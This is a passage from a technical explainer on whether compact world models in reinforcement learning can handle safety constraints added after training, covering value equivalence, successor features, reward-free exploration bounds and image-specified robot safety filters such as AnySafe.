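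These figures are for a single state and action. Grimm and colleagues collected a million transitions in catch, an average of about 1,300 for each of its 750 state-action pairs. If one action in one state had a hidden failure probability of 0.001, 1,300 transitions would contain about one or two failures, and the standard error of the estimated probability would be almost as large as the probability itself. Using a model with the full rank of 250 instead of a smaller one would not reduce this uncertainty.

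A smaller model can require less data. If the same mechanism causes the failure in all 400 state-action pairs of the earlier example, a model with one shared failure probability can combine their data and needs about 100,000 trials in total, compared with about 40 million for a model with a separate probability for each pair. But if the hazard is concentrated in a few states, the shared estimate is too low in those states.

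Adding a cost function does not always require new data, because the average of every function can be computed from the same recorded transitions. This is harder when the new function depends on outcomes that the recordings rarely contain.

A designer who only needs an upper limit on the hazard needs less data. About 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.001. However, if the true probability is 0.001, 3,000 trials have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the designer would usually have to accept a higher limit or collect more data.

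## Can one compact model serve constraints that are not known in advance?

People often add constraints after training. A city may ban fast deliveries near a school, or a robot arm's owner may want it to avoid a new shelf. A model that matches only reward and one listed cost can be very small, but it isn't guaranteed to predict the costs of these new constraints correctly. A model that was accurate for every possible cost function would cover them, but it could not be compact.

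### Every possible cost

A model with order-one equivalence for all policies and all functions must be the true environment. One such function is 1 in a single state $x$ and 0 in all others. Its average over the next state is the probability of reaching $x$, so a model that matches this average after every action has the correct probability of reaching $x$. The same argument applies to every state, so all the model's transition probabilities are correct. If the available model class excludes the true environment, no model in it has this equivalence.

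Asking only for correct value functions doesn't avoid this. PVE for every cost, unlike PVE for one reward, leaves just one model. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a policy $\pi$, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $c$ list the cost of each state. The Bellman equation for cost then has the solution

$$v^c_\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}c.$$

If the model gives the right cost value for every $c$, it has the same inverse matrix as the environment and therefore, when $\gamma > 0$, the same $P_\pi$. One policy per action is enough to determine all the dynamics.

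### Matching features instead of costs

People usually write constraints in terms of a few features of the state, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$, such as speed, energy use or the presence of bystanders. A designer can therefore try to cover these features without knowing which costs people will build from them.

Order-one equivalence for a set of features covers every value function that is a linear combination of them. Grimm and colleagues (2020) gave the example of an agent that sorts states into clusters and assigns the same value to all states in a cluster. Its model needs only the right probability of moving to each cluster. With 100 states in 10 clusters, the model has to match 10 functions instead of 100.

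A new constraint comes as a cost function, however, and not as a cost value. Even if the cost is a linear combination of the features, the cost value may not be, because it also depends on where the policy leads. Successor features solve this problem by adding up each feature over time:

$$\psi_{i,\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(S_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big].$$

If the cost is $c=\sum_i w_i\phi_i$, the same weights give its value:

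$$v^c_\pi(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_{i,\pi}(s).$$

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) uses the same identity to combine several kinds of return into one. By this identity, if a world model is PVE for each feature, treated as a reward, it gives the right value for every cost in the features' span. If the model is also PVE for the actual reward, it is jointly equivalent for all those costs, at any budget. Constraints on new combinations of the features, such as the factory's soot limit, take no extra capacity.

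#### A cost inside the span and a cost outside it

Suppose a delivery robot rolls down a ramp into an arcade. Rain makes the ramp slippery and also drives people into the arcade. The robot therefore arrives fast among a crowd on half of its trips and slowly in an empty arcade on the other half. The model has the two features "fast" and "crowded", and it predicts the average of each correctly but pairs them the wrong way round:

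| Arrival | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, crowded | 50% | 0% |
| Fast, empty | 0% | 50% |
| Slow, crowded | 0% | 50% |
| Slow, empty | 50% | 0% |
| **Expected cost: 2 if fast, plus 1 if crowded** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Expected cost: 1 if fast and crowded** | 0.5 | 0 |

The model correctly evaluates any cost that adds a penalty for speed to a penalty for crowds, because such a cost lies in the span. It completely misses a cost for speeding through a crowd, which lies outside the span even though it depends on the same two quantities. If the designer added "fast and crowded" as a third feature, all four probabilities in this small example would be determined, leaving only the true model. In a larger problem, the model could still omit everything the three features don't cover.

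A cost close to the span is nearly safe. Suppose the new cost differs from some combination of features by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state and action. The model is right about the combination. The leftover cost is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction, in the model as in the environment, so the predicted cost value is off by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent ignores the leftover cost and predicts only the value of the combination, the bound is half as large. With the full cost function, a leftover of 0.01 per step at $\gamma=0.95$ still allows an error of 0.4, so the combination has to match the cost very closely in a long task.

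The designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ for a new constraint before retraining anything, by fitting weights to its cost on recorded states and actions and taking the largest error. For speeding through a crowd, the best fit is half of "fast" plus half of "crowded" minus 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 for all four combinations of the two. An error that large shows that the model needs another feature, but a small error is reassuring only if the recordings include the states that matter.

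### How much data an open list takes

A designer who wants to accept any later cost also needs more data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores without any reward, then plans for whatever reward functions it receives without collecting more data. The paper's guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them after the exploration.

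Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and the agent's total reward must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues proved that when the reward function is not known in advance, $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough and every method needs at least $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. When a single reward function is known in advance, $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by the number of states.

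Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed the remaining gap for environments whose dynamics may differ from step to step. The requirement for arbitrary rewards is $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$, which an earlier algorithm already achieved. For a fixed list of rewards, which may be long but not exponentially so, their own algorithm needs

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

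episodes. The first term is smaller than the requirement for arbitrary rewards by the full factor of $S$, but the second can hide the saving. With 100 states and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds show no saving at $\epsilon=0.1$. At $\epsilon=0.001$, the fixed list takes about a fiftieth of the data.

The factor of $S$ comes from letting someone choose the reward after seeing the data. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states and the designer records the outcome of 10,000 trials. If 50 states named in advance each have a cost of 1, the estimated average cost is typically off by about 0.004. If someone instead looks at the estimates first and assigns the cost to the states whose probabilities were underestimated, the model underestimates the average cost by about 0.04. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing the larger error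 to 0.004 takes 100 times as much data.

A city council that bans fast deliveries has not studied the model's errors, so its rule statistically resembles a cost named in advance, even though it arrives late. A guarantee against every possible rule requires the factor of $S$, but many designers will not need the full factor.

#### States that are hard to reach

These guarantees also hold when the agent knows very little about some states. Jin and colleagues have the agent practice reaching each state at each step of the episode, then collect data with a random mixture of the policies it learned. Some states are too hard to reach for any policy to collect enough data about them, so the analysis excludes states that every policy visits with probability below $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. With $S=100$ states, $H=10$ steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, this threshold is 5 in a million.

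Ignoring these states is harmless when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, and each adds at most $H$ times its probability to the error, so together they add at most $\epsilon/2$. A catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 falls outside that range, so the designer has to divide all costs by 1,000. Keeping the original accuracy then requires dividing $\epsilon$ by 1,000 as well, which multiplies the number of episodes by at least a million.

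#### From open rewards to constraints

Miryoosefi and Jin showed that an agent that can plan for any reward can also solve constrained problems with little extra data. The agent explores once, without knowing the rewards or costs. It then gives each kind of return a weight, uses its learned model to find a good policy for the weighted sum, and runs that policy for one real episode to measure the returns. If the returns miss the target, the agent shifts the weights toward the returns that are out of bounds and plans again. The final policy runs one of the policies found this way, chosen at random for each episode. To get the best reward within the budgets, the agent repeats the procedure with different reward targets.

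With $d$ kinds of return, the whole procedure takes about

$$\min\{d,S\}\cdot\frac{H^4SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithms and a term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Data needs therefore grow with the number of constraints, but only until that number reaches the number of states. The designer can write the constraints after the exploration, provided that the recorded episodes show what each step would have cost. But the guarantee covers only the final policy, which may exceed the limits by up to $\epsilon$. The test runs along the way, on the order of $H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, have no such protection.

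Miryoosefi and Jin also give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. If the transition probabilities and all the returns are linear in $k$ known features of the state and action, about $k^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. This is the most favorable case for a compact model with an open list of constraints, but it still excludes costs outside the features' span. Unlike successor features, it also requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the features.

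### What an agent with many goals must know

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* approaches the question from behavior instead of data. It assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic and can pursue goals that consist of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then work out every transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

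$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An agent this capable must therefore contain an accurate model of the environment, whether or not it has a separate component for one. But if an agent only pursues goals for the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

The bound is weak for rare hazards. With $\delta=0.1$ and 1,001 subgoals, it limits the error to 0.024 for a probability of 0.5. For a probability of 0.001, the limit is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of that probability would require sequences of about 222,000 subgoals.

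In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, in line with the bound. This happened even though the agent's complete failure at some goals violated the theorem's assumption.

#### Does the theorem extend to constraints?

The theorem is about reaching goals and does not mention budgets. A robot can stay within a budget without a model by always going slowly, since it then never overheats. Earning as much as possible within the budget does require knowledge, because the best mix of actions depends on the probability $p$ of overheating. If the one-step robot acts optimally with a budget of 0.1 and chooses "fast" 20% of the time, an observer can infer that $p$ is 0.5.

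The same reasoning applies to any next state. Suppose that state has a cost of 1 and the agent can avoid it by taking a less profitable action. If the agent does as well as possible with a budget below $p$, its choices reveal $p$. An agent that could do this for every cost would therefore reveal all the transition probabilities, but an agent built for two listed costs need only reveal what those two costs depend on.

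The original theorem requires a deterministic agent, so it would not cover the robot, whose policy is random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this requirement for agents with $\delta$ below one half, but the resulting bound is looser. The extended theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, but only if the goals refer to real states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot that only has to keep its camera images free of visible smoke need not know anything about a temperature that the camera doesn't show.

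### Constraints given as pictures

*AnySafe* tests an open list of constraints in practice. Its safety filter accepts a picture of a situation to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table. The world model's encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$. A small additional network, the projector, maps both $z_c$ and the robot's current latent state $z$ to vectors, and the safety margin is

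$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos\big(\text{angle between the two vectors}\big).$$

The margin is lowest when the current situation looks most like the forbidden one. During training, the filter treats randomly chosen images from the world model's data as constraints and learns a safety value for each combination of $z$ and $z_c$, so it needs no retraining when a user supplies a new constraint image. A threshold calibrated on labeled pairs of images determines how similar a situation can be to the forbidden one before it counts as a failure.

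The first experiment used a simulated car whose world model had learned from 4,000 recordings without failure labels. The adaptable filters faced 50 different constraint images, while the fixed filters had to avoid only a circle in the middle of the area:

| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Safe starts that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| True state, fixed constraint | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| True state, adaptable | 96.4% | 98.8% |
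| Latent state, fixed constraint | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Latent state, adaptable | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Latent state, adaptable, no projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Accepting new constraints lowered the latent filter's accuracy by about two points. The projector was essential because raw similarity between latent states is a poor indicator of how far apart two cars are. The same filter could enforce different distances. With thresholds calibrated for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 meters, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 meters, though 8% to 12% of runs still entered the forbidden area.

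Another variant compressed the state too far. Its filter received both the current state and the constraint in projected form, and only 50.4% of safe starts stayed safe. The projector had learned to compare positions and had discarded the car's heading. Position is enough to describe the constraint, but the filter also needs the heading to predict whether the car will violate it.

In a second experiment, a person steered a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps toward forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter on. The objects came too close to those regions less than 2% of the time. Three separate filters, each trained for one region, could not enforce arbitrary constraints. When the picture showed a place between two of the training regions, none of the three classified it as unsafe, but the adaptable filter did.

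*AnySafe* covers only constraints that resemble images in its training data, and its projector needs detailed labels. If the encoder maps pictures of a hot robot and a cool one to the same latent state, they specify the same constraint. Users can specify new constraints, but the projector also restricts these to features the designer chose. In the sweeping task, it learned from the objects' positions, so a user who submits a picture of a red object to forbid red objects would probably get a filter that forbids the object's location.

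### General models and small ones

A model that learns to predict observations or latent states without reference to reward may retain quantities it was not explicitly trained to keep. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, with 15 million parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers, trained on camera images and actions. In a task where the agent pushes a block, small networks estimated the positions of the agent and the block, and the block's angle, from the latent state with correlations of 0.99 or higher. A designer could base a new constraint on any of these quantities.

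When Maes and colleagues turned the model's predictions for a robot arm back into images, the overall scene was right, but finer details such as the angle of the gripper were partly lost. The model's prediction error jumped when an object suddenly moved to another place but did not rise significantly when an object changed color, so the model might be a poor fit for constraints that depend on color. The frozen encoder in the maze with the movable block had also learned without reward, and it still failed to preserve information about the block.

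Larger models keep more information. A linear readout recovered the block's angle better from a big encoder pretrained on about 124 million images than from the small model, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.90. But planning with the big encoder took up to 48 times as long, and the small model did better on two of the four control tasks. When capacity is tight, detail that is irrelevant to the task can also displace what the planner needs, as in the low-rank experiments where value-equivalent models beat maximum-likelihood ones. A compact model built for known limits is the more sensible choice for a machine whose limits are permanent, such as a furnace with fixed caps on temperature and emissions, while a general model is more useful for a household robot whose owners keep adding rules.

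A designer who keeps the original recordings can also label them with a new cost later and retrain the model, since the recordings usually contain far more information than a compact model retains. Maes and colleagues trained their model on a single GPU in a few hours, which suggests that retraining a small model for each new constraint is often practical. Retraining works only if the recordings include the new hazard, so even a compact model needs data from broad exploration.
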